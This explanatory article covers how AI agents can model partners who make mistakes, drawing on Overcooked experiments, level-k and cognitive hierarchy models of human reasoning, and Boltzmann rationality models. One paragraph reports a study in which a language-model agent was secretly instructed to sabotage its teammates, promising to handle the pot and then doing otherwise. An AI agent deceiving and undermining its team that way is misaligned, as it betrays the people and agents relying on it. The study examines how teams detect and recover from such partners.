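# How AI agents can model and adapt to partners who make mistakes

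## Why does it matter whether an agent assumes its partner is competent?

Human-AI coordination is a branch of artificial intelligence research on software agents and robots that share tasks with people. An agent controls only its own actions and has to predict those of its partner, which may be a person or another machine. Partners often don't take the best action, but the simplest prediction is that they are fully competent and will do whatever best serves the shared goal. Many standard methods make this assumption by default, and it can seriously hurt performance in cooperative work.

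### A kitchen with two cooks

Much of the research uses a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced it for this purpose. Two cooks move around a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait twenty time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each delivery earns both cooks 20 points. Because they always receive the same score, this is a common-payoff game, unlike a zero-sum game such as chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

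A cook's policy is the rule that says which action it takes in each situation: one of four moves, waiting, or "interact". The agent's best response is the policy that scores highest given how the partner actually behaves. If $V(\pi_A, \pi_P)$ is the expected score when the agent follows policy $\pi_A$ and the partner follows $\pi_P$, then

$$BR(\pi_P) = \arg\max_{\pi_A} V(\pi_A, \pi_P).$$

This formula takes the partner's policy as an input, so someone has to supply it. If the policy is wrong, the formula gives the best response to a different partner from the one the agent has.

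Carroll and colleagues give an example from a cooking game of how assuming competence can go wrong. A person stands near the dish dispenser and a finished soup, while the agent faces another pot that still needs an onion. The layout makes it easier for the person to carry onions and for the agent to deliver soup, so the best joint plan is for the person to turn round and fetch an onion. Instead, the person seems about to pick up a dish. An agent that assumes competence expects the person to turn round, so it keeps walking towards its own dish dispenser. Both are then fetching dishes for one soup, and nobody is filling the other pot. The person's shortfall is the gap between what they did and the best action for the shared goal. Here it was small, and the agent could probably have made up for it by fetching the onion itself.

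Agents usually come to assume a competent partner through self-play, in which an agent trains by playing with copies of itself. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) point out in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* that self-play agents coordinate well with each other only because each is used to partners about as good as itself. The copies also share the agent's conventions, which are arbitrary but common ways of coordinating, such as which side to pass on. Some conventions are opaque to outsiders. Carroll and colleagues cite agents for the cooperative card game Hanabi that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) again found distinct conventions among self-play agents in Overcooked.

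The partner's policy can also come from recorded human play. Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning to train a model to copy the recorded actions. Given a description of the situation, the model returns a probability for each action. Carroll and colleagues trained agents alongside such a model, and overall these agents scored better with real people than self-play agents did.

### Why mistakes help an opponent and hurt a teammate

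Self-play had produced agents that beat human experts at Go, and those agents had never trained with humans either. Carroll and colleagues explain the difference with two small game trees, in which the agent chooses left or right and then the human does.

In the zero-sum tree, the agent plans for the worst case and goes right, expecting a skilled opponent to hold it to 3 points. The opponent blunders, and the agent gets 7. In the common-payoff tree, the agent goes left because it expects a competent partner to then choose the branch worth 8 to both. The partner blunders, and both get 1, the worst result in the tree. The agent wrongly expected perfect play in both games, but the error hurt it only in the common-payoff game.

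The asymmetry is general. Suppose that self-play has settled on a pair of policies $(\pi^*, \sigma^*)$ from which neither player can gain by deviating alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Let $V$ be the agent's score, and let the other player depart from $\sigma^*$ to some other policy $\sigma$. In a zero-sum game $\sigma^*$ already holds the agent's score as low as possible, so

$$V(\pi^*, \sigma) \ge V(\pi^*, \sigma^*).$$

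In a common-payoff game $\sigma^*$ already makes the shared score as high as possible given $\pi^*$, so the inequality turns round:

$$V(\pi^*, \sigma) \le V(\pi^*, \sigma^*).$$

A self-play agent never scores below what it planned for against a weak opponent, because an opponent's departures from the play the agent expects can only raise the agent's score or leave it unchanged. The agent may still miss chances, since it does not look for ways to exploit the opponent. A partner's departures, however, can only lower the agent's score or leave it unchanged.

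The inequality shows the direction of the effect but not its size. In many joint tasks, a strong agent can make up for a weak partner. By 2019, mixed teams of people and AI agents had done well in the video games Dota and Capture the Flag, though Carroll and colleagues suggest this may reflect the agents' individual ability more than coordination. Assuming the partner is competent does the most harm when the agent's action is worth little unless the partner does its part.

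### How competent is competent enough?

A little arithmetic makes this concrete. Keep the payoffs of 8 and 1 from the shared tree, and add, purely for illustration, a safe action that pays 4 whatever the partner does. In the kitchen, the ambitious action might be to go for the dish and count on the partner for the onion, and the safe one to do both jobs alone, slowly. If the partner comes through with probability $p$, the ambitious action pays on average

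$$8p + 1(1-p) = 1 + 7p,$$

which beats 4 only when $p > 3/7$, or about 43%. For a high payoff $H$, a low payoff $L$ and a safe payoff $S$, the threshold is $(S-L)/(H-L)$.

An agent that assumes its partner is competent sets $p = 1$ and always takes the ambitious action. With a partner who succeeds 30% of the time, it expects 8 points a round but averages 3.1, less than the safe 4. An agent that assumes its partner is incompetent always plays safe and gets 4, even with a partner who succeeds 90% of the time, when the ambitious action would average 7.3. With these payoffs, distrust is the worse mistake, because distrusting a perfect partner loses 4 points a round, while trusting one who always fails loses 3. If the safe payoff rises to 6, the threshold moves to 5/7 and trust becomes the worse mistake, losing 5 points a round compared with 2 for distrust. Neither assumption is therefore a cautious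 default for all payoffs.

The calculation also treats $p$ as fixed, but the agent can often change it. If mentioning the onion to the partner raises $p$ from 0.3 to 0.9, the best available average rises from 4 to 7.3, so the agent could spend up to 3.3 points' worth of time mentioning it. This does not help if the partner cannot reach the onions. The agent therefore needs some idea of why the partner fails, as well as how often.

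### Why a partner falls short

Suppose the person in the kitchen does not put the onion in the pot. One possible reason is that they can't. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) represents a partner's capability as a list of yes-or-no entries, such as whether the partner can handle onions or use a particular knife. If the entry is "no", attempting the action has no effect. Persuasion cannot change the entry, so the sensible response is to divide the work differently. In the paper's simulated kitchen, an agent that assumed its partner was fully able kept planning steps the partner could not carry out, while an agent that estimated capability made this mistake much less often. Inability is hard to diagnose, however, because someone who always leaves the bulky object to a household robot may be unable to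 lift it or may simply prefer not to.

The person may instead wrongly believe that the pot is full, which would make fetching a dish reasonable. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) makes the general point that actions which look poor in the real world may be nearly optimal under a person's mistaken model of how the world responds. Its algorithm estimated the mistaken model from tasks with known goals, then used it to infer what the person was trying to do in new tasks and help them do it, without correcting their false belief.

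An agent can instead correct its partner's false belief. Gao, Gong and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Mind Modeling for Explanation Generation in Complex Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, built a virtual robot cook that gave an explanation whenever the user's apparent plan differed from its own. They name three possible causes of such a mismatch: the user has a different goal from the one the robot expects, performs the wrong action, or does not know what an action requires or does. The robot did not try to distinguish these causes. It explained the current goals and next actions of both cooks, and showed pictures of the kitchen before and after the action. In a study with 27 usable participants, teams that got these explanations finished their first order faster than teams that got none (p = .044), though the overall comparison of the three test groups was not significant (p = .152). On the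 second order, which was for the same dish, there was no detectable difference. This evidence is weak, but it is roughly what one would expect if users lacked knowledge that they could also gain by doing the task once. More recently, *BASIS* (2026) tested whether AI models detect a false belief behind a user's request when following the request literally would not achieve what the user wants.

Other mistakes are noise, where the person knows what to do and means to do it but presses the wrong key. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) separates these slips, in which a few false steps are followed by a correction, from mistakes in the plan itself. A slip needs no explanation, so the agent can estimate how often slips happen and prefer plans that still work after one. The 3/7 calculation fits this case best. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When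 It Matters)* (2025) created such partners by adding controlled amounts of noise to a skilled onion-preparing agent. The agent under study had to work out from experience alone how reliable each partner was.

Planning mistakes often come from not looking far enough ahead. Planning every step to the end takes a lot of effort, so people tend to plan as far as some promising intermediate state and then plan again. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) bases its model of human behaviour on this habit. In one puzzle in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, a player who wants a gem doesn't plan far enough ahead and locks it out of reach. An agent can foresee an error like that but may be unable to undo it, so it should help before the partner moves, either by giving a warning or by doing the step the partner is about to overlook. However,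 a partner who departs from the predicted plan isn't necessarily planning badly. Tisnikar and colleagues recorded 225 games by 15 people and found that they often strayed from the single course the planner predicted, in a kitchen where several courses work about equally well.

Other partners have the right plan but carry it out late. Carroll and colleagues noticed that their planning agent lost much of its score when paired with a model of human play, because it expected its partner to move optimally and people moved far more slowly. In the same year, *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (2019) tested robots with simulated humans who had limited control, looked only one step ahead, or "panicked", which combined slowness with a habit of stopping. Simmons and colleagues have since used measurements of human physiology to build slowness into simulated partners for a spacecraft landing task,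 in which one player controls the main engine and the other the side thrusters. These partners need 140 to 190 milliseconds on average to act on what they see, and another 120 to 150 to recover before the next action. They also miss changes in speed smaller than about 7 to 11% of the current speed. At 50 frames a second, the partner is reacting to what it saw seven to ten frames earlier, so an agent that treats the partner's thrust as a response to the present will misjudge what the partner is doing. The agent can compensate by starting manoeuvres early and leaving the partner time to respond.

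### Behaviour that only looks like error

The person who reached for the dish may not have made a mistake. Perhaps in every kitchen they have known, whoever stands nearest the soup serves it. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) isolates this case with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score a point if they choose the same one. An agent trained in self-play settles on one lever and scores perfectly with a copy of itself. It scores nothing with an agent from a separate training run that has settled on a different lever, although neither agent lacks any skill or information about the game. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) gives the everyday example of self-driving cars that avoid each other flawlessly in simulation but then drive on the wrong side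 of the road in the society they enter.

An agent that mistakes a different convention for incompetence will explain things its partner already understands, or take work away from a capable partner. It can instead adopt the partner's convention, which matters most when the partner cannot switch. For that reason, *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) counts rigid conventions as a safety risk. Sometimes the agent can choose an option that needs no convention. Suppose two strangers are paid only if they pick the same lever, and nine levers pay 1 while the tenth pays 0.9. If both pick at random among the nine, they average 0.11, but if both pick the tenth, they get 0.9 every time. The agent can also try to persuade the partner to use a better convention. *ConventionPlay* (2026) trains agents to probe a partner's behaviour and decide whether to follow or lead.

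A partner may also cause problems because it doesn't share the agent's goal. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) put four language-model agents in a kitchen and gave one of them hidden instructions to work against the others part of the time, for instance by promising to handle the pot and then doing something else. Explanation and patience don't help with such a partner. Its teammates did best when they described the breakdown in the same message that named the agent responsible, and they recovered by doing the work themselves, since nothing they said could change its behaviour. But suspecting bad intent behind every mistake can also hurt the team. When Heo and colleagues told the agents to look harder for whoever was causing a problem, teams in which all four members were cooperating served 37.5% less soup.

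## How many steps ahead do people reason about each other?

While the agent in the kitchen predicts the person, the person is also predicting the agent. If the person expects the agent to bring the onion, they should go for a dish. But if they expect the agent to go for a dish because it is counting on them for the onion, they should get the onion after all. This reasoning has no natural stopping point. Game theorists usually end it by assuming a Nash equilibrium, which requires everyone's expectations of the others to be correct. Behavioural economists have instead measured where people stop, mostly in one-off games between strangers for small sums of money, and usually find that they stop after one or two steps.

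### Two models of limited reasoning

Level-k reasoning is a model in which people differ in how many steps they take. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others at all, and most versions of the model have them choose at random, with every action equally likely. A level-1 player best responds to level 0, a level-2 player best responds to level 1, and so on. If $P_k$ is the behaviour of a level-k player, then

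$$P_k = BR(P_{k-1}) \quad \text{for } k \ge 1.$$

Everyone above level 0 therefore believes that all the others reason exactly one step less than they do. They reason correctly from that belief, but it is usually wrong.

Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, made the belief more realistic. In a cognitive hierarchy, a level-k player thinks that the others are a mixture of all the lower levels. If $f(h)$ is the true share of level-h players in the population, a level-k player believes the share to be

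$$g_k(h) = \frac{f(h)}{\sum_{l=0}^{k-1} f(l)} \quad \text{for } h < k,$$

and zero for every level from k upwards. Such a player gets the relative numbers of shallower thinkers right but overlooks anyone who thinks as far as they do, or further. Camerer and colleagues justify this by people's overconfidence about their own skill and by the limits of working memory. For the shares themselves they use a Poisson distribution,

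$$f(k) = \frac{e^{-\tau}\tau^k}{k!},$$

where the single parameter $\tau$ is the average number of steps. With $\tau = 1.5$, about 22% of people are at level 0, 33% at level 1, 25% at level 2 and 13% at level 3, which leaves less than 7% for all higher levels.

### Guessing two-thirds of the average

The standard test is a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. Economists call it the beauty contest because John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers tried to pick the faces that other readers would pick.

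Two-thirds of the average can't exceed 66.7, so there is no point in guessing higher. If everyone sees this, there is no point in guessing above 44.4 either, and the argument continues until only zero is left. Zero is the equilibrium. The two models of limited reasoning give very different numbers:

| Level | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess ($\tau = 1.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 on average | 50 on average |
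| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 22.8 |

In the level-k column, each guess is two-thirds of the previous one. In the hierarchy, a level-2 player believes that everyone else is at level 0 or 1. Those levels make up 22% and 33% of the population, so the player takes 40% of the others to be at level 0 and 60% at level 1. They expect an average of $0.4 \times 50 + 0.6 \times 33.3 = 40$ and guess two-thirds of that, 26.7.

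Each further step changes the hierarchy guess less, because deeper thinkers have a more accurate picture of the population. With these shares, the group averages about 33.5, so the winning guess is about 22.3. A player who reasons all the way to zero loses, and makes the same mistake as someone who expects a competent partner in the kitchen. Their logic is sound, but it assumes other people are more capable than they are.

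In *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995), groups of 15 to 18 people played four rounds, each with a prize of 20 German marks, then about $13. The multiplier was one-half for 48 people, two-thirds for 67 and four-thirds for 51. In the first round, nobody guessed zero when the multiplier was below one, and the average guess was 27.1 with one-half and 36.7 with two-thirds. Almost half of the guesses with these two multipliers were close to one or two steps from 50, and no more than 10% were at three steps or beyond. The clusters moved when the multiplier changed, so people weren't just drawn to certain numbers. They also didn't do badly, because the best guess would have been about 13.5 with one-half and about 25 with two-thirds, both near the second step.

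Camerer and colleagues fitted their model to 24 sets of guesses from such games. The estimates of $\tau$ had a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.30, but they varied between groups: 1.0 for a group of chief executives, 1.1 for a group of 80-year-olds, 2.8 for portfolio managers and 3.7 for game theorists. In a variant whose equilibrium was 72, raising the stakes from $1 to $4 per person roughly doubled the estimate. Across 60 estimates from other kinds of games, the middle half ranged from 0.98 to 2.21. Camerer and colleagues suggest 1.5 as a general first guess, which is reasonable for a group of strangers but is little help in predicting any one of them.

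### Telling one way of thinking from another

A single guess is weak evidence of how someone reached it. A guess of 22 might come from two steps of level-k reasoning, or from ruling out everything above 67, taking the middle of what is left, and multiplying by two-thirds.

One remedy is to have the same person play many games. In 1994, Stahl and Wilson had people play ten games with three possible actions per player. They classed roughly a quarter of the players as level 1, half as level 2 and a quarter as equilibrium players, and found almost nobody at level 0, according to the summary in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication* (Georganas, Healy and Weber, 2015). But with only three actions, different ways of thinking often lead to the same choice.

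*Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games* (Costa-Gomes and Crawford, 2006) used 16 games to distinguish between decision rules. Each player had a range of allowed guesses, such as 300 to 900, and a personal target, such as 0.7. Players earned more the closer their guess came to their target times the other player's guess. In one pair of games, a player with a target of 0.7 faced someone whose target was 1.3 in the first game and 1.5 in the second. This small change raised that player's equilibrium guess from 300 to 500, while someone who reasoned only a step or two would adjust much less. Across all the games, each decision rule produced a different sequence of guesses.

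The 88 players changed partners every game and got no feedback, so they had little chance to learn. Each game allowed between 200 and 800 different whole-number guesses, yet 43 players guessed exactly the number predicted by a single rule in at least seven games. Twenty of them followed level 1, twelve level 2, three level 3 and eight equilibrium. Costa-Gomes and Crawford also recorded, for most of the players, which numbers they looked up before guessing. With that information and stricter checks, they classified 55 of the 88, including 29 at level 1, 14 at level 2 and only one at level 3. Although the model describes many players very precisely, it explains little about the other 33, more than a third of the total, because the analysis could not reliably identify a rule they followed.

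Arad and Rubinstein (2012) instead made the reasoning as easy as possible in *The 11–20 Money Request Game*. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other also gets a bonus of 20 shekels. The obvious request is 20, the best response to 20 is 19, the best response to 19 is 18, and so on. The bonus doesn't reduce what the other player receives, so players have no reason to forgo it out of kindness.

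Arad and Rubinstein gave economics students at Tel Aviv University one of three versions of the game. In the "cycle" version, a player who asks for 20 also gets the bonus if the other player asks for 11, which makes 20 more attractive. In the "costless" version, every number from 11 to 19 guarantees the same 17 shekels, so choosing a lower number in that range after an extra step of reasoning doesn't reduce the guaranteed payment.

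| Number chosen | Level | Basic version (108 players) | Cycle version (72) | Costless version (53) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 6% | 13% | 15% |
| 19 | 1 | 12% | 47% | 40% |
| 18 | 2 | 30% | 22% | 21% |
| 17 | 3 | 32% | 10% | 9% |
| 11 to 16 | 4 or more | 20% | 7% | 16% |

Nearly everyone who chose 17, 18 or 19 in the basic version explained the choice as a chain of steps down from 20. Most of those who chose lower numbers said they were guessing, and only one person described a fourth step. In equilibrium, half of the choices in the basic version would have been 15 or 16, but only 7% were.

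### Limited ability or a low opinion of others?

Someone who stops at level 2 may be unable to reason further, or may be able to but not expect anyone else to. The difference matters to an agent because it can change what a partner expects by announcing its plan, but a partner who can't work out a good reply needs a simpler task or more help.

To test ability directly, Costa-Gomes and Crawford had 148 other people play the same 16 games against a computer. They told these players which rule the computer followed, trained them to work out its guesses and paid them for responding well. A large majority could identify the guesses of any of the main rules, including equilibrium. This suggests that the untrained players fell short mainly because of what they expected others to do. However, the training may have given people an ability they lacked, and a test of understanding had removed about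 a fifth of those who turned up.

Results from the money request game also suggest that how far people reason depends on what they expect others to do. Arad and Rubinstein handed out the basic and cycle versions at random in the same classes, so the two groups should have been equally able. Yet 32% took three steps in the basic version and only 10% did in the cycle version, probably because people expected more requests for 20 in the cycle version and so stopped at 19. Arad and Rubinstein conclude that people rarely take a fourth step because they don't believe others will take a third. They suggest this may in turn reflect a limit on how many nested thoughts people can follow. Psychologists have found that most people lose track of a sentence with four nested thoughts, each about what the other person is thinking.

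Other results are hard to explain by players' expectations of others alone, because the best choice didn't depend on what the opponent did. When only two people play the two-thirds game, the lower number always wins, so zero is a safe choice whatever the other person does. Camerer and colleagues found that 24 students at a community college guessed 54.2 on average in this version, and their most common guess was 50. Another 24 at Caltech, a university known for science, averaged 21.7, and their most common guess was 0. Georganas and colleagues likewise changed the payoffs of a guessing game so that one action was best against any opponent, and very few people chose it.

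Georganas and colleagues also had people play each game against three opponents: a random participant, the person with the highest score on a set of reasoning quizzes and the person with the lowest. Some players changed their strategy against the stronger opponent, as expected if they were adjusting their beliefs. But neither their own quiz scores nor their estimated levels predicted which players did. Both explanations therefore seem to be true of some people, and an agent can't tell which one applies to its partner from a level estimated in ordinary play.

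### Does a person keep the same level?

If a person's level were a fixed trait, an agent could measure it in one task and use it in the next. Georganas and colleagues tested this with two families of games. The first had four games presented as payoff tables, in which each further step of reasoning led to a lower-numbered action. The second had six of Costa-Gomes and Crawford's guessing games. People's levels were moderately consistent across the first four games, and the same people usually ranked higher. Levels and rankings showed virtually no consistency across the guessing games. Participants also took quizzes, some of which measured general intelligence and memory, but their scores mostly failed to predict their levels.

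The players also matched the exact level-k guesses much less often than Costa-Gomes and Crawford's players had. Georganas and colleagues attributed this to the instructions. The earlier experiment had explained the games at length and required players to pass a test on calculating best responses, which may have prompted them to think in those terms. If so, level-k reasoning is one of several rules of thumb, and how a task is presented affects whether people use it.

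Some evidence, however, suggests that people do reason at a stable level. Stahl and Wilson reported in 1995 that 35 of 48 players were stable between two sets of games, though Georganas and colleagues note that the test was lenient because it counted a player as stable if there was at least a 15% chance that they still had the same type. Camerer told them of a stronger result from 22 similar games, in which a person's average level in the first half explained 37% of the variation in the second half. People are probably fairly consistent within one kind of game and much less consistent across different kinds.

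An agent that relies on an old estimate of how people reason can lose money after even a small change in the rules. Given how people played the basic money request game, asking for 17 shekels earns the most on average, 23.0, which is the 17 shekels plus a 30% chance of the 20-shekel bonus. In the cycle version, the same request earns 21.4, while asking for 18 earns 27.4. An agent that applied the distribution of levels from the basic version to the cycle version would therefore earn about 6 shekels less per game than it could.

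### Where the reasoning starts

Few people seem to be at level 0, but everyone else's choice depends on what they imagine a level-0 player would do. In the money request game, this assumption matters little, because 19 is the best response both to someone who always asks for 20 and to someone who chooses at random. In other games, the assumption about level 0 can determine the outcome.

In the earlier lever game, nine levers pay 1 and a tenth pays 0.9. If level 0 picks at random, a level-1 player expects 0.1 from each of the nine and 0.09 from the tenth, and so picks at random among the nine. All higher levels do the same, so two such players match only 11% of the time. But if the tenth lever stands out and level 0 picks it 12% of the time instead of 10%, it is worth $0.9 \times 0.12 = 0.108$ to a level-1 player, and each of the others is worth about 0.098. Every player from level 1 upwards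 then picks the tenth lever, so a change of two percentage points in the assumed behaviour of level 0 raises the match rate from 11% to 100%.

Researchers can't easily infer the right starting point from players' choices alone. Crawford and Iriberri fit data from a hide-and-seek game well by assuming that level-0 players favour eye-catching locations, and they estimated that many players were at levels 3 and 4. Arad and Rubinstein report that Penczynski later studied the arguments players gave in the same game and found that they had no common starting point and that only a few took more than two steps from their own. Some of the depth that Crawford and Iriberri estimated may therefore have come from their assumption about level 0.

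Random behaviour is also an odd starting point for joint work, because a cook who ignores everyone else still tries to make soup. *Bounded Reasoning* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2026) uses a level-0 player that pursues its own goal without modelling anyone else, an idea taken from earlier work by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues. That player is an attacker in a computer-security game, and the experiment didn't test whether people reason this way. But the same definition would suit a kitchen, and a designer building level-k reasoning into a robot has to choose how to define level 0.

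### How well do the models predict new games?

A model of people is useful to an agent if the agent earns more by acting on it. Camerer and colleagues measured this by comparing what players actually earned on average, what someone would earn by best responding to the model's predictions, and what someone would earn if they knew exactly how often the others chose each action. The possible gain is the difference between average earnings and earnings with that exact knowledge. They estimated $\tau$, the average number of steps people think, from four sets of games and made predictions for a fifth, repeating this for each set. Best responding to the cognitive hierarchy's predictions captured between 17% and 71% of the possible gain. Best responding to equilibrium predictions captured between 3% and 39% in four of the sets and earned slightly less than the average player in the other.

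*General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2026) combines the theory with a language model. Manning and Horton gave GPT-4o written instructions describing different depths of strategic reasoning, then chose the mixture of instructions whose answers best matched Arad and Rubinstein's data. They generated 883,320 new games by varying features such as the range of choices and the size of the bonus. Some were cooperative and others zero-sum. They drew 1,500 of these games at random and had 4,500 people each play one.

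In the average game, the instructed language model assigned people's actual choices 1.48 times as much probability as the cognitive hierarchy did, 1.38 times as much as equilibrium did and 1.54 times as much as GPT-4o did without the instructions. The hierarchy did no better than equilibrium by this measure, although it had clearly done better in Camerer and colleagues' data, so its formula may generalize less well than the earlier results suggested. The idea that people reason to different depths was still useful, because it improved a language model that had presumably already learned a great deal about people.

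### From strangers to teammates

Most of these experiments differ from teamwork because the players didn't share a payoff and met only once. Applying the results to an agent's partner is therefore an inference, though some evidence comes from games closer to teamwork.

The closest game to the kitchen example is the stag hunt, which extends the choice between an ambitious and a safe action to groups of any size. The ambitious action pays off only if everyone chooses it. With the earlier payoffs, it is the better choice only if the chance that everyone else chooses it is more than 3/7. A level-1 player expects a random partner to choose it half the time, which is enough. With two partners, the chance that both choose it falls to a quarter, so the level-1 player switches to the safe action. Players at every higher level make the same choice as level 1 in both cases. With $\tau = 1.5$, Camerer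 and colleagues' model predicts that 89% of people will choose the ambitious action in pairs and 89% will choose the safe one in groups of three. People in real groups also choose the safe action more often as the groups get larger.

A partner's choice in this game depends on how reliable they think other people are, not on whether they are at level 1 or level 5. An agent that wants the ambitious outcome would do better to show that it is reliable than to work out how deeply its partner thinks.

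Depth matters more when the team has to split up the work. Camerer and colleagues studied a game in which 12 players each decide whether to enter a market that has room for only some of them. If everyone were at level 1, they would all enter when there was room for more than half and all stay out when there was room for fewer. In practice, the number of entrants rises fairly smoothly with the room available, even though the players can't communicate. In the hierarchy model, deeper thinkers fill the gaps they expect shallower ones to leave, almost as if they moved later. Two cooks who each think one step ahead may both go for the dish, but if one thinks a step further than the other, that cook will get the onion. On this account, an agent should aim to be one step ahead of its particular partner, since going further can lead both to choose the same task again.

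Repetition seems to change people's expectations more than how deeply they reason. Nagel wrote all the guesses on a blackboard after every round. In one group playing for two-thirds of the average, the median guess fell from 35 to 17, then 9, then 3. Nagel found that people were mostly starting from the previous round's average and taking about two steps from there, rather than reasoning ever more deeply. Two steps remained the most common depth in all four rounds, although by the last round 44% of those playing for half the average took three or more. People also tended to adjust in the direction that would have corrected their last error. In *Level-k reasoning and time pressure in the 11-20 money request game*, Lindner and Sutter had people play the 11-20 game repeatedly and found little learning at best.

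People did better when they had to write down a complete strategy. In *How to Play 3x3 Games*, Selten, Abbink and colleagues (2003) asked participants for strategies that could play any two-person game with three actions each, and entered them in five successive tournaments. In games that had an equilibrium without random choices, the strategies played such an equilibrium 51% of the time in the first tournament and 74% in the last. When a game had several, they favoured the one with the highest joint payoff. This is encouraging for teams, but writing and revising a strategy is far more deliberate than reacting to a partner in a kitchen.

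The survey *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* points out that where repeated play settles can depend on how it began, so a model of people's first moves also helps to predict the eventual outcome. With a new partner, it is sensible for an agent to assume at first that the partner reasons one or two steps ahead. Nagel's results suggest that after a few rounds the agent should pay more attention to what just happened, because the partner's next prediction will probably start from there.

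## How can a partner's errors be written into an agent's model?

To compute a best response, an agent needs a formula or program that gives a probability for each of its partner's possible actions. Level-k models provide one, but their players never slip above level 0. Most other models start with the best action and describe how people depart from it.

### Random errors

The most common of these models is Boltzmann rationality, in which people choose better actions more often, but not always:

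$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}.$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\beta$ controls how strongly value affects the choice. When $\beta$ is zero, every action is equally likely. As $\beta$ grows, the best action becomes almost certain.

Suppose that fetching the onion is worth 8 and fetching a dish is worth 6. At $\beta = 1$, the person fetches the onion with probability

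$$\frac{e^{8}}{e^{8}+e^{6}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2}} \approx 0.88,$$

and at $\beta = 0.5$ the probability falls to $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$. Only the difference between the values matters, so costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. If the dish were worth 1 instead of 6, a person with $\beta = 1$ would choose it about once in 1,100 times. The size of $\beta$ also depends on the scoring. If a soup earned 1 point instead of 20, $\beta$ would have to be 20 times larger to describe the same behaviour.

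The model has only one number to estimate, $\beta$, and an agent can use it in an unfamiliar kitchen if it can work out the value of each action there. The model works for slips, but not for people who usually get something wrong. With two actions and a $\beta$ of zero or more, the probability of the better action is never below 50%, so the model can't represent a partner who picks that action only 30% of the time.

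*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces the constant $\beta$ with a function of the situation, $\beta(s)$, so the model can represent a cook who is reliable at the onion dispenser but careless near a crowded counter. The 50% floor remains unless $\beta(s)$ can be negative.

### Errors that repeat

The more serious problem is that Boltzmann errors are independent of each other. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of someone who walks to work by route A four days running, although route B is shorter. If B is worth 8 and A is worth 6, the model with $\beta = 1$ gives route A a 12% chance each day. Four days of A in a row should happen about once in 5,000 times. Yet the prediction for the fifth day is still 12%, because the formula uses only the current situation:

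$$P(a_t \mid s_t, \text{all earlier choices}) = P(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Re-estimating $\beta$ helps only a little, because even at $\beta = 0$ the model gives route A a 50% chance. The agent could instead conclude that the person prefers route A, which would improve its predictions. But it might then recommend the longer route to someone who wants to get to work quickly.

Laidlaw and Dragan's solution is to apply the exponential formula to whole policies instead of separate choices. If $J(\pi)$ is the average total reward from following policy $\pi$, the Boltzmann policy distribution is

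$$P(\pi) \propto e^{\beta J(\pi)}.$$

This gives the agent an initial belief about which policy the person follows, which it updates after each action it observes. In a simplified example, suppose 88% of people habitually take route B, 12% take route A, and everyone departs from their habit one day in ten. After the agent sees a person take route A once, the probability that A is their habit rises from 12% to 55%. After four days in a row on route A, it is 99.9%, and the agent predicts route A for the fifth day with 90% confidence.

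A real task has far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan approximated the distribution for Overcooked in three steps:

1. They trained a neural network that takes the situation and a list of 1,000 random numbers, and returns a probability for each action. Each list produces a different policy. The training favoured policies that scored well, while a second network supplied a penalty that kept the policies varied.
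2. They drew 50,000 policies from this network and had each one play a game.
3. They trained another network on those games to predict the next action from everything that had happened so far. During a game with a person, this network takes in the person's actions and adjusts its predictions.

These steps require a known reward but no data from human play. Laidlaw and Dragan tested the predictions on Carroll and colleagues' recordings of human pairs, using three kitchen layouts and games of about three minutes. The policy distribution predicted people's actions nearly as well as a behaviour-cloning model trained on other human games. Ordinary Boltzmann rationality did no better than random guessing. That comparison is a little unfair to Boltzmann rationality, because most of the recorded actions were "stay", and a model can score well by always predicting inaction. With those actions removed,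 Boltzmann rationality improved but still did worse than the other two models.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested teamwork by pairing their agents with a human proxy instead of real people. In all three kitchens, agents trained with the policy distribution scored higher than those trained with Boltzmann rationality. Agents that could remember the partner's earlier actions did about as well as agents that couldn't, even though learning a partner's habits had clearly improved prediction. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that agents with memory were harder to train.

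The model also assumes that most people's policies are close to the best one. Each policy is a fixed rule, so the model can represent a cook who always walks the long way round the counter, but not one who stops doing so after watching the agent.

### Errors from too little planning

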